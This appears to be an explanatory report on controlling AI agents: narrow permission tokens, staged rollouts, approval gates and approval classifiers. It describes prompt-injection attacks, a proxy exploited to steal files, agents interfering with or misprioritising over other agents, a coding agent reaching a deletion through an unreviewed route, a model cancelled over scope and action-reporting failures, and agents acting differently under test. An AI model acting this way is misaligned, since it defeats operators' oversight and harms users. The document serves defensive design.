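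Keeping credentials in a proxy prevents theft but not misuse, because the proxy will attach a credential to any request that passes its rules. Cowork had a related weakness in its network limits. Its proxy allowed connections only to approved destinations, but an outside researcher reported that an attacker could use one of them to take a user's files. Anthropic now treats each approved address as permission to use everything the service there can do, and its proxy also checks that a request belongs to the user's own session.

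Anthropic had written that proxy itself, and says that the standard isolation software held up while the company's own additions failed. Operators would probably do better to rely on well-tested tools than to build a sandbox from scratch. Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Cowork's virtual machine shut out the security software that corporate customers use to watch their computers, and the logs they can export afterwards do not replace live monitoring. But isolation can also reduce interruptions. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, users saw 84% fewer requests for permission.

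### What narrow tokens change

A model may try to delete a file in one run and only read it in the next, so ordinary tests cannot easily separate the effect of a token with narrow permissions from luck. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) let the model choose an action once, then replayed the same request under different tokens, restoring the system to the same state each time. The test used five small open-weight models and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, all with malicious instructions in something the agent read.

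The models chose an action outside the task in 2,054 of 6,374 valid decisions. A broad token let 1,649 of those actions through, while narrow tokens let none through. With the broad token, the rate ranged from 8.9% of decisions for the most resistant model to 37.8% for the least resistant.

That zero nearly follows from the definition of harm. Hagverdiyev counted an action as harmful only if it fell outside the task's scope and the service carried it out, so any check that worked properly had to score zero. He also wrote the scopes by hand, and writing them is the hard part in practice. The more informative results are that the narrow tokens blocked no permitted request and that no agent caused harm on its next attempt after a refusal. Depending on the model, agents behaved safely after 54% to 100% of refusals, though giving up on the task counted as safe.

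Two of the three narrow set-ups had extra protection, but neither did better than the plain narrow token. One required proof that the sender was the token's rightful holder. This stops a thief from using a stolen token, but in these attacks the rightful holder was misusing it.

### Working out what a task needs

Noyan tried to automate the part that Hagverdiyev did by hand. The dataset had 600 task descriptions from a fictional company with six departments, and each description was labelled with the permissions the task needed from a list of 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the descriptions to predict these permissions and tested it on the other 100. An agent received a permission only if its department's role allowed it and the model predicted that the task required it.

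Noyan scored each permission from one to three points by risk, so an agent holding all of them scores 31. Limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of the points. Also limiting them to the permissions predicted for each task removed 84.4% in total. That left fewer than five points per task, of which only about half a point was access the task did not need. This difference is a strong argument for limiting permissions by task instead of by job title.

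However, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. An operator with 1,000 tasks a day would have about 230 that fail or wait for someone to grant more access. The percentage of points removed does not reflect this problem, since a system that refused everything would score 100%. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use that required high precision and under 10% of tasks short of a permission. No version met it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, came closer to the 10% limit, with 11% of tasks short, but it gave 42% of tasks access they did not need. Either model could also grant too much if an attacker had tampered with the task description.

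Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions, so better prediction would not remove the difficulty entirely. An agent might be able to find a meeting time either by reading one person's full calendar or by seeing the free hours of everyone in the company. Neither option contains the other, so someone has to judge which is more intrusive. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found that about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, had no single smallest set, compared with 3.2% of tasks on Google's interface. Official risk ratings may not settle the choice, since Microsoft gives the same risk level to one grant that reaches 11 functions and another that reaches 355.

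### When agents grant access to other agents

Common tools for building agents do not enforce the rule that a sub-agent gets only a subset of its parent agent's permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. It checked for protection against four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra powers through prompt injection, and a compromised sub-agent. The three frameworks had no built-in protection against any of them. MCP had partial protection against stolen tokens and none against the other threats. The researchers ran an attack on LangGraph but judged the others from their code or specification.

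Practice may be worse than the specifications. In a survey cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, Zhou and colleagues found that more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without checking who was calling. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker that issues a narrower token at each handover and checks every call. In 2,000 simulated handovers, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it inherited the main agent's credential. They acknowledge that the size of this gap depends on how large they made the simulated environment. More usefully, they found that the number of actions the sub-agent could perform matched the size of its task, however large the environment was. They have not yet tested the broker with a live model. They work for VotalAI, which sells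 a product based on the same principles.

Even if a broker stops a main agent from granting permissions it doesn't have, the main agent can still grant a sub-agent more than the sub-agent needs. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models manage teams of sub-agents through 41 office-style projects, and measured the share of granted files that the sub-agents opened. Claude Fable 5 did best at 49.2%, and GLM-4.7-Flash did worst at 11.7%. The models were better at choosing tools. For eleven of the twelve, sub-agents used between 67% and 80% of the tool types they received.

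Opening a file does not prove that the sub-agent needed it, so these figures are only a rough measure of excess. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, on which coding agents often both left out permissions that a task required and added ones it did not.

Training can help with both errors. *From Procedures to Permissions* used written instructions for common jobs, which show what each step requires, to produce examples of well-chosen grants. Training an open-weight Qwen model on these examples raised its score for files on the same test from 35.4% to 59.5%, higher than any of the twelve models above scored. The share of the work it completed also rose, from 45.0% to 56.6%. In one project about a disputed land boundary, the untrained model gave an image analyst a whole folder and three tools. The trained model gave the analyst read access to three files and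 finished all five parts of the project, one more than the untrained model.

This is encouraging because it suggests that agents can do useful work with tight permissions. But about 40% of the files granted still went unopened, and prompt injection could make a manager act against its training. An operator would still need a broker to set the upper limit on permissions.

### The objection that this cannot scale

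Kanchi (2026) argues in *Permitted but Unauthorized* that least privilege for each task is not achievable at scale. Assignments change by the hour, but organisations grant permissions by role and change them too slowly to match every support ticket. Human workplaces manage despite this because employees generally leave their colleagues' work alone, even when their permissions would let them interfere.

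Kanchi tested whether agents show the same restraint. Two agents shared a system for releasing software, and each had a written assignment covering only its own release. Either could technically cancel the other's work. The experiment varied whether the agents were competing, whether the menu of suggested actions included interfering with the other agent, and whether the menu described what the agent would gain by interfering. Kanchi ran each combination 52 times on each of three models.

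No agent interfered when the menu left interference out, although the tool for it was available throughout. When the agents were competing and the menu listed both the action and its payoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs of similar tests. They mostly said that interfering would be harmful or unfair, and seldom mentioned that the work was not theirs. As a simple precaution, an operator can leave other agents' resources off the menu. Relying on the newer models' restraint would be unwise, because the models differed so much and the tests were small.

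The objection is right about access rules that people write by hand, but Kanchi's own remedy makes it less convincing for software. In a second setting, where each agent had a security incident to resolve by a deadline, Kanchi added a program that checked every call against the record of assignments and refused any that touched another agent's incident. The agents' permissions stayed as broad as before, but in effect each agent could now reach only its own task. Without the program, the affected agent missed a deadline it could have met in 15 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek. With it, both agents finished their work on time in every run.

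Narrowing permissions also takes little computing time. Dantuluri and Sundi measured about three millionths of a second for each check and five for issuing a narrower token. It is still hard to know what each task requires. Where a record already exists, such as a ticket, an order number or a clinic's list for Tuesday, software can turn it into a scope, and the objection mostly fails. Open-ended work such as "find out why sales fell" has no such record, so software has to guess and may withhold a permission the task needs, as happened in 23% of Noyan's tasks.

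Kanchi's assignments were deliberately clear, and disputed or shared ones would be harder to enforce. Even with clear assignments, the check failed to prevent some harm. A few agents exaggerated the severity of their own incidents to move ahead in the queue, and in one run, which used an AI judge instead of the fixed program, this made the other agent miss its deadline. Each of these agents changed only a record it was allowed to change. Similarly, a scheduling agent with permission to mark its own clinic's patients as urgent could delay patients at another clinic without editing their appointments.

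## Widening an agent's authority in stages

An agent with a narrow token can still misuse the access it has, and its operator cannot know beforehand how often it will. Many operators therefore use a staged rollout, in which they give the agent more users, access or independence step by step and test it before each step.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors call this "progressive deployment" in their May 2026 guidance. They recommend starting with restricted access, adding independence gradually while people keep oversight, and evaluating the agent continuously to decide when to expand or reduce its authority. They give no thresholds or sample sizes for this, so each operator has to choose its own.

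### The usual ladder

A shop could introduce its refund agent in six stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Handles past or invented complaints in a copy of the shop's systems | Whether it can do the job at all, and how it responds to prompt injection |
| Silent running | Receives live complaints and records what it would do, while staff handle them as before | Whether it copes with real customers, and where it disagrees with staff |
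| Suggesting | Drafts a decision that an employee can use or ignore | Whether its advice helps staff or misleads them |
| Acting with approval | Issues a refund once an employee agrees | Whether its tool calls have the intended effect |
| Acting within limits | Issues refunds of up to $50 alone, and staff check every one afterwards | How it performs when nobody can stop a payment beforehand |
| Acting with sampled review | Does the same, but staff check one refund in ten | Whether its performance lasts as the volume grows |

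The early stages are safe because the agent changes nothing real, but this also limits what they can test. In silent running, an agent never sees the results of its actions. This matters little for a refund, which takes one call. But repairing a server might take twenty commands, each depending on the result of the last, so a silent test stops being realistic after the first command. Simulations need to be repeated because an agent may act differently when it gets the same prompt again. Industrial equipment needs additional test stages.

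An agent can stay below the highest level of authority indefinitely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independent an agent is separately from how capable it is. The essay defines five levels by the user's role, from least to most autonomous: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A very capable agent can stay at a low level if it has to consult its user before each action. The shop might decide that refunds above $1,000 will always need an employee's approval, however good the agent's record is.

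### Cases, access and independence

An operator can increase the number of cases an agent handles, its access, or its independence from human checks, each without changing the others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more access and less independence.

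In the expected-loss formula, more cases raise N, wider access usually raises L, and fewer checks lower c. Suppose the shop gives its agent ten times as many complaints, grants it access that raises the typical loss from a bad refund tenfold, and drops an approval step that used to stop 90% of bad refunds. Without that step, the share of bad refunds that get through is ten times as large. Each of the three changes alone would multiply the expected loss by 10, so together they multiply it by 1,000 if nothing else changes.

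Changing one thing at a time also makes failures easier to trace. If the shop makes all three changes in the same week and the share of wrong refunds doubles, it will not know which change to reverse.

### What a gate needs

A gate is the decision point between two stages. The operator should choose the measure, the threshold and the sample size before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to find a measure on which the agent did well.

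Suppose the shop will let its agent act within limits if staff agree with at least 95 of its next 100 decisions. An agent whose true agreement rate is only 90% would pass by luck about 6% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 96%, which is above the threshold, would fail about 21% of the time. With 500 decisions and the same 95% threshold, the weaker agent would almost never pass, and the better one would fail about 10% of the time.

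Allowing repeated attempts weakens a gate. If the weaker agent can retake the 100-decision test until it passes, it has about a one in four chance of passing within five attempts. The shop can avoid this by counting earlier results, or by allowing another attempt only after someone has fixed a known fault.

Someone also needs the power to refuse to widen the agent's authority, preferably someone who does not lose money or status if the launch is late. The agent should have no say in the decision. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones on its own.

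The operator also needs a rule for reducing an agent's authority. The agencies recommend taking back access and autonomy after failures, and restricting permissions automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly. It makes sense to demote an agent faster than to promote it, because a few days of extra approvals usually do less harm than letting a faulty agent continue. But a rule that demotes an agent after any error would be too sensitive. If the shop accepts one small error in 1,000 refunds, an agent that errs at that rate and makes 500 refunds a week will make at least one error in about 39% of weeks. The shop could demote the agent immediately for a serious failure and set a higher threshold for minor ones.

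### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. The model was supposed to do more complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September.

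*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting the actions it had taken. The second result is a particular problem for a staged rollout, because an agent that misreports what it did can pass later checks too if staff rely on its own account of its work.

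This gate held even though a launch was only weeks away. But OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, and one refusal does not show how many unsafe models have passed. Operators also need their own gates for released models, because developers cannot test a model with every operator's tools, data and permissions.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system issues prescriptions for acne. Its developer, Nolla Health, says it is the first AI system in the US that a state regulator has authorised to issue initial prescriptions rather than renewals. A patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

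ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot is limited to adults and to treatments applied to the skin, and that it excludes severe acne. According to the company, the AI system can choose only from treatments approved in advance.

The pilot gives the system more independence as the number of patients grows. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For patients 101 to 500, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a sample.

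Published accounts differ on the details of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology describes approval by one physician, then daily reviews, then a weekly sample. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company's blog post, describes independent approval by two physicians, then a review of every case at least weekly, then a 10% sample each month. The article adds that physicians will continue to review every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a human.

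ABC News also lists the conditions for moving to the next stage. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve each move in writing. These conditions cover most of what a gate needs, but neither account includes a rule for returning to an earlier stage.

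The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set out the state's terms in *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which it signed with the company and the state's licensing division. The agreement lasts twelve months and relaxes certain state rules only for the services in the company's proposal. The safety protocol is part of that proposal, and all parties must sign any change to it, so the company may not loosen the stages on its own. The company's terms of service may not exclude liability for physical or medical harm caused by the system. The state also declares in the agreement that it is not endorsing the technology.

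Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review before it goes on sale.

### An older pilot, still at its first stage

Nolla's pilot is too new to have results, but a similar one began in Utah in January 2026. The company Doctronic uses AI there to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each drug class and about 10% after that. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it started, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

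Doctronic's results looked better before launch than in live use. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that the system's recommendations matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases. That figure appears to come from a test of urgent care, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions. *Prescription Refills by AI?* describes the test, in which the AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. In the first five months of real renewals, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew.

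Fierce Healthcare also reports that at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second physician reviewed a request only when the first did not approve it and asked for more information. The second figure therefore cannot be lower than the first figure, because the extra review could only add approvals. If Doctronic had to meet Nolla's 95% target, it would fail on the first figure and pass on the second. An operator who defines "agreement" after seeing the results can choose whether the system passes.

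An agreement rate of 91% may still be good. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other, and describes the risk in the disagreements as generally mild. If physicians often disagree among themselves, no system could agree with all of them, so a gate should allow for some disagreement.

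### What a run of clean cases can show

Suppose that reviewers check n cases and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p.

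| Clean cases | Upper bound on the failure rate | Upper bound if reviewers notice only half of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

After 100 patients without a serious adverse event, Nolla could rule out a rate above about 3% with this level of confidence. After 500, it could rule out a rate above about 0.6%. It would need about 30,000 such patients to rule out a rate above 0.01%, or one in 10,000. A single serious adverse event would raise the bound to about 4.7% after 100 patients and 0.9% after 500.

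The system may fail much less often than these upper bounds. The main reasons to expect few serious injuries come from outside the pilot. Doctors have prescribed topical acne treatments for decades, and the system cannot prescribe anything stronger. The same 500 clean cases would be poor grounds for letting a system prescribe drugs that can kill at the wrong dose.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, that future cases resemble past ones, that each case adds new information, and that reviewers notice every failure. Doctronic's co-founder says that many of its patients return almost immediately for a second or third renewal, and reviewers learn less from several renewals for one patient than from the same number for different patients. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles. A physician who approves a prescription cannot see a reaction that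 will start two weeks later, so reviewers also need reports from patients.

Sampled review is much weaker at finding rare failures. With a 10% sample, reviewers miss nine failures on average for each one they find, and the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one failure only if there are 29 or more. Nolla's rule that physicians review every side effect should help catch harm that patients notice, but not a prescription that fails to work.

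### How a good record can mislead

A system can fail consistently on a kind of case that has not come up yet. Suppose one patient in 200 has a condition that looks like acne in a face scan, and the system always gets it wrong. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it. The overall failure rate would be only 0.5%, well within the 3% bound, but every patient with that condition would get the wrong treatment. A rare disaster is even easier to miss. If an agent destroys a database once in 10,000 tasks, it has about a 95% chance of getting through 500 tasks without doing so.

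Early cases are also often easier than later ones, because operators sensibly start with simple work. Doctronic left out injectable drugs for safety and hopes to add some later, including drugs for diabetes. Its record with tablets will be little evidence of how well it handles injectables. Requiring 250 reviewed renewals for each class of drug addresses this problem well, because the system has to qualify for independence again in each new class.

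Changing an agent's model can make earlier safety evidence unreliable. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, so an operator cannot assume that a newer model is at least as safe. Smaller adjustments can have the same effect. Physicians considered Doctronic's system overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription on clinical grounds, and the company says it can "tune the system" to approve more. That could help patients, but it would also make wrongful approvals more likely, and the earlier reviews would not measure by how much. After an update, an operator can run the new version on stored cases and then return the agent to an earlier stage for a while. The stored cases will reveal old mistakes that have come back, but they may miss new kinds.

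The Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies warn that agents based on large language models may behave differently when they are being tested, and may act as if under evaluation even when they are not. A long clean record under close supervision may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent will do alone. The agencies recommend testing agents at different levels of autonomy and under varied conditions. Operators can also choose cases for review at random after the work is done, so that the agent cannot predict which ones a person will check.

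Finally, the people who run a pilot may want it to pass. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic agreement, which it had learned about only after the fact, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It warned against letting financial motives override the duty to patients. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the state had no interest in any company's financial results and that each agreement was a "controlled test".

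The reply deals with the state's motives but not the companies'. Doctronic's physicians produced the agreement rates, and Nolla's chief medical adviser belongs to the physician team that oversees its pilot. Outside checks can reduce this conflict of interest. Utah has started an independent review of Doctronic's data, and its agreement with Nolla allows state-vetted auditors to examine the company's results. So far there is little sign that pressure has rushed Doctronic through its stages. It stayed in the first stage for at least seven months, and the pilot has dropped one drug from its list. The state may lack the capacity for these checks, though, since it has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

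### The cost of waiting

Keeping an agent at a low stage can also cause harm. Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US result from patients not taking their medication, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting prescriptions. Pavelle has a commercial interest in these numbers, and nobody knows how many of those deaths faster renewals would prevent. But if the system works as well as a physician, keeping it at a low stage will leave some patients without medicine.

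Demanding very strong evidence can therefore do more harm than it prevents. At five minutes a case, reviewing 30,000 acne prescriptions would take 2,500 hours of physicians' time. That might be worthwhile for a system that could kill patients, but it is hard to justify for one that prescribes skin creams. Prolonged review can also wear out reviewers, who may then approve cases without reading them properly.

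The failure rate of the existing process is a better standard than perfection. If the shop's staff get 2% of refunds wrong, it makes little sense to hold back an agent with a 1% error rate until it reaches 0.01%, provided that its mistakes are no larger or harder to fix than theirs. The shop could also extend the agent's authority to small refunds first. After a few hundred good decisions, it could move refunds under $50 to sampled review while employees continue to approve larger ones, where mistakes are more expensive. Most customers would then get their money sooner.

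## Approval before an action runs

An approval gate holds an action until a person or program allows it. The shop's rule that an employee must approve any refund above $1,000 is an example. People who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them, so a gate that holds too many harmless actions may catch few harmful ones.

### How a gate works

Suppose a customer writes that a sofa never arrived, and the agent proposes a $1,400 refund. A well-built approval gate handles this request in four steps.

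1. Software outside the model classifies the call by its possible harm, the chance that it is wrong, and how easily the shop could reverse it.
2. If the call is risky enough, the software holds it and stores its exact contents, including the amount and the card.
3. A reviewer gets a description of what the call will do, based on those contents and the shop's own records.
4. The reviewer allows the call, refuses it or changes it, perhaps to $200 for late delivery. The software then runs exactly what the reviewer approved. If the agent alters the call afterwards, the software asks again, and if nobody answers within a set time, it refuses.

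The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval before an agent takes any high-impact action. They suggest checkpoints for system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They would also quarantine any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. This would have stopped the patching agent in their example from clearing the firewall logs.

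The shop's rules might look like this:

| Proposed call | Possible harm | Chance of error | Reversal | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Very small | Low | Nothing to reverse | Runs at once |
| Refund $40 to the card used for the purchase | Small | Moderate | Difficult, but the loss is small | Runs, and staff check a sample later |
| Refund $1,400 to the same card | Large | Moderate | Difficult | Waits for an employee |
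| Refund any amount to a different card | Large | High, since fraud often looks like this | Difficult | Refused |
| Delete a customer's order history | Large | High, since refunds never require it | Only from a backup | Refused |

### Who decides what needs approval

The agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. An agent that misjudges an action will often also misjudge whether to ask about it. If the PocketOS agent guessed, as it said, that its deletion would affect only the staging environment, it had no reason to stop and ask. Prompt injection makes the problem worse because an attacker who can redirect an agent can also persuade it that the action is routine. Operators can safely let an agent request more approvals than the rules require, but not fewer.

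The gate also needs protection. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026), a catalogue of practices for automated software delivery, warns that only authorised people should be able to remove or bypass a manual gate. Claude Code's screening program by default blocks the agent from changing its own permission settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, it also blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to its own control window, which could have the same effect.

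A gate can also fail because it covers only some of the ways an agent can reach an outcome. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks such as deleting old stored files. When the agent could not find the usual command, it often edited the file that listed the stored objects, which had the same result. It did this because the editing tool was available, not to evade review. The screening program reviewed commands but not edits inside the project folder, so 93 of the 253 actions that changed something went unreviewed. The shop can avoid this gap by putting its gate at the payment service, which can hold every refund above $1,000 however the agent produced the request.

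### What the reviewer needs to see

A request that reads "The agent wants to issue a refund. Continue?" gives an employee almost no information for judging the refund. A useful one might read: "Pay $1,400 to the customer's card ending 2291. The courier has a signature for this sofa from 3 March. The shop cannot recall the money once the bank has paid it." The employee now knows who would receive what, what the shop could lose, and why the refund may be wrong.

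*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such details help. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what the user prohibited and how the agent made the file.

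The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed each group of 20 a different version of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
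| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of organising those facts around the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, organising them this way reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers made seven wrong approvals out of 30 with each of the two fuller screens.

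The description the reviewer sees has to come from a record of what the agent did, because a confused or hijacked agent may describe its own action wrongly. That record can also have gaps. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to produce such descriptions detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer would get no warning about the other 13.

Shell commands are particularly hard to review. In 31 of the 290 reports of file misuse by coding agents that Zhong and colleagues examined, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that can be regenerated, but in another the build instructions make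 the same command delete the source code and its history.

One system runs the command first, in a container whose earlier state the software has saved. The software records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted, then gives a short report to an AI reviewer. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise the software restores the saved state. On 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. The reviewer blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

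This method works for effects that stay inside the container. Nobody can rehearse a payment or an email to a customer this way, so the reviewer still depends on a good description of those actions.

### What 1,053 testers approved

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of approval prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic then tested its approval classifier, the AI model that screens Claude Code's tool calls, on the same commands.

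| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Asking a person about every command added 0.6 percentage points to the classifier's result. Under the expected-loss formula, all else equal, losses would be nearly eight times as high with the testers alone as with the classifier alone.

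The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if the two had made their mistakes independently. This suggests that the commands that were hard for the classifier were hard for people too.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Engineers call this decline approval fatigue. It explains only part of the result, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

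The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were working in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result while announcing that the classifier would become the default. With over 1,000 testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, so the main doubt is whether the setting resembles real work.

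Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better. They refused 45% of unsafe requests with the least detailed screen and 76% with the most detailed. They had agreed to act as reviewers and made only 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. People seem much better at reviewing a few requests when that is their job than at noticing one bad command among dozens while trying to finish something else.

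Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps based on the kind of work they were doing, and an AI model graded the harm.

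Outside experiments, many users turn off constant prompts. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had allowed every action in advance because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. People who keep the prompts may still approve actions without checking them when they face a deadline. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* notes that pressure to release software can have this effect on manual approval steps.

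### Where to ask

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The high approval rate is consistent with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users may reject a plan because they want a different design, rather than because they have noticed a danger.

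The difference still suggests that people engage more with plans than with single commands. A plan describes in words what the agent intends to do, and the agent presents it once, before a refusal would waste any work. A single command is harder to interpret, and refusing it interrupts work already under way. Operators could therefore ask for approval of the plan, and after that only for actions that are risky or go beyond it.

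Approving a plan is not enough, because an agent that meets an error may improvise, as the PocketOS agent did. Software would also have to turn the plan into a scope, like the token scopes described earlier, and hold any call outside it.

Asking for approval less often also makes careful review practical. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers with the best screen took about 33 seconds per decision. At that speed, reviewing every call from an agent that makes 10,000 tool calls a month would take about 92 hours. If only 100 of those calls could do serious harm, reviewing just those would take less than an hour.

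### How an approval classifier works

A classifier can screen the calls that nobody has time to read. Anthropic described the design of Claude Code's classifier in March 2026.

1. **Allowlist.** Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without a check, as do narrow commands that the user has approved in advance. Edits to files inside the project also run, because the user can review them in the version history.
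2. **Fast filter.** Other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to an AI model that answers only "block" or "allow". Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. **Slower check.** If the fast filter objects, the model examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. This second look rescues most of the harmless calls that the filter stopped.
4. **Response.** An allowed call runs. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without trying to get around the block.

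The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. An agent might claim that the user had implicitly approved an action, or that a file was its own, and these claims could mislead the classifier. Anthropic also withholds the results of tool calls, because attackers hide instructions in web pages and files. The classifier can block an attempt to send passwords to an outside address without reading the file that prompted it.

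Withholding this material makes some decisions harder. If the agent asks to cancel a computing job by its number, for example, the classifier cannot check who owns the job or whether the agent invented the number. Cursor, whose code editor PocketOS was using, instead lets its classifier open files before deciding. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command to run a script may be safe or dangerous depending on the script's contents. Opening files gives the classifier better evidence but may also expose it to an attacker's text.

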